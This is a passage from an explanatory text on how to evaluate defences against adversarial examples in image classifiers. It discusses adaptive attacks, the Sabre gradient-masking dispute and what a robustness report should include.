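Getting no warnings doesn't prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. They also calibrated the thresholds on the same image classifiers they used for the main results, so the clean separation between noisy and ordinary networks may not hold for new networks.

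### Why a new defence needs its own attack

The remedies in these tests have little in common. Attacking one defence required averaging over thousands of points, while attacking another required a substitute gradient for JPEG compression. Deep neural rejection adds an extra class for suspicious pictures, and the attack had to keep its pictures out of that class. DLR failed on this defence because the scores for unusual pictures are almost equal, which makes the loss's denominator very small. A standard attack that combined all these remedies would still have none for a defence that fails in some other way.

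Tramèr and colleagues reached the same conclusion after breaking 13 defences. These defences had appeared after the guide by Carlini and colleagues, and their designers had tried to write adaptive attacks, so instructions and good intentions evidently weren't enough to ensure reliable evaluations.

Croce and Hein also note that papers that try to follow the guidelines can still get their evaluations wrong, but they blame the lack of a test that works reliably without tuning. Their results on 49 models support this, since a fixed set of attacks corrected nearly all the published figures. Adaptive attacks are also harder to compare, because two people will write different ones, and one person may be better at it. Pintor and colleagues concede that whether an attack is really adaptive is still largely a subjective judgement.

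Both arguments hold for the defences they are based on. Standard attacks suit adversarially trained networks, but designers are most likely to claim a large improvement when their defence has an unfamiliar component.

### The Sabre dispute

IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the Sabre defence for 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Nicholas Carlini argued that Sabre's published evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking, and traced it to a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

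The Sabre team responded by modifying the defence and adding a component not described in their paper. Carlini found a second bug in the new version and, by changing one more line, reduced robust accuracy to below baseline levels. After he posted his findings online, the team changed the defence again. He disabled one line of code during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

The two sides in effect used different standards. The authors responded to a successful attack with a version of Sabre that the attack no longer broke, while Carlini treated each version as a new defence that needed its own attack. Carlini's standard is sounder, because an adversarial example against the original Sabre disproves the claim about the original, whatever the authors add later, and surviving an attack written for an older version is little evidence that the newer one is robust.

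Disabling a line of the defence's code during the attack is legitimate as long as the resulting picture also fools the complete defence. An attacker can use any altered copy of a model to look for a perturbation, but the final test has to use the real model.

Carlini's standard places a heavy burden on people who propose defences, because they can show that they tried an adaptive attack but not that they tried hard enough. The researchers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke seem to have accepted this readily. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all of them before publication, and all but one group, which didn't reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

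Carlini also helped to write the 2019 guide, the study of the 13 defences and the paper on indicators, so these sources aren't four independent opinions about how to test a defence. Their factual claims are easier to trust, because anyone with the model can check them by running the adversarial examples through it.

### What a report should state

The strongest papers, as Carlini describes them, make claims such as 95% accuracy on MNIST under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.3. Such a claim rightly leaves out the attack's settings, but the evidence for it has to include them, or readers can't tell whether the search was thorough. A full report would contain:

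- the accuracy on unchanged pictures, and how many test pictures the evaluator used
- the norm, ε, the scale of the pixel values, and what the attacker knows about the defence
- the software and version used for each attack
- the loss, optimizer, step size, number of steps, number of restarts and starting point
- the settings that the evaluator tuned, and how many runs the tuning took
- robust accuracy when an error found by any of the attacks counts
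- the results of the checks, including the ones that gave warnings
- the trained network and the code for both the defence and the attacks

Some of these details seem minor, but leaving them out makes attacks harder to compare. For example, "FGSM with 1,000 steps" leaves out whether there were restarts, so the equal-compute comparison on the TRADES network relies partly on a later paper's account of the settings.

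An attack's result is valid even if the attack was tuned on the test images, because every adversarial example it finds is real. Readers still need to know about the tuning to reproduce the result and to judge whether a comparison with an untuned attack was fair.

Publishing the code matters most when the evaluation is wrong. Carlini could trace Sabre's result to a single line of code because he had the original repository. From the paper alone, he could have seen the warning signs but not found their cause.

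A short statement about the TRADES network, based on the work of Gowal and colleagues, could read: "With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, the network classifies 84.92% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and at most 53.05% remain correct under attack. An image counts as an error if tuned PGD, MultiTargeted or a mixture of the two succeeded. The three attacks together used up to 560,000 gradients per image."
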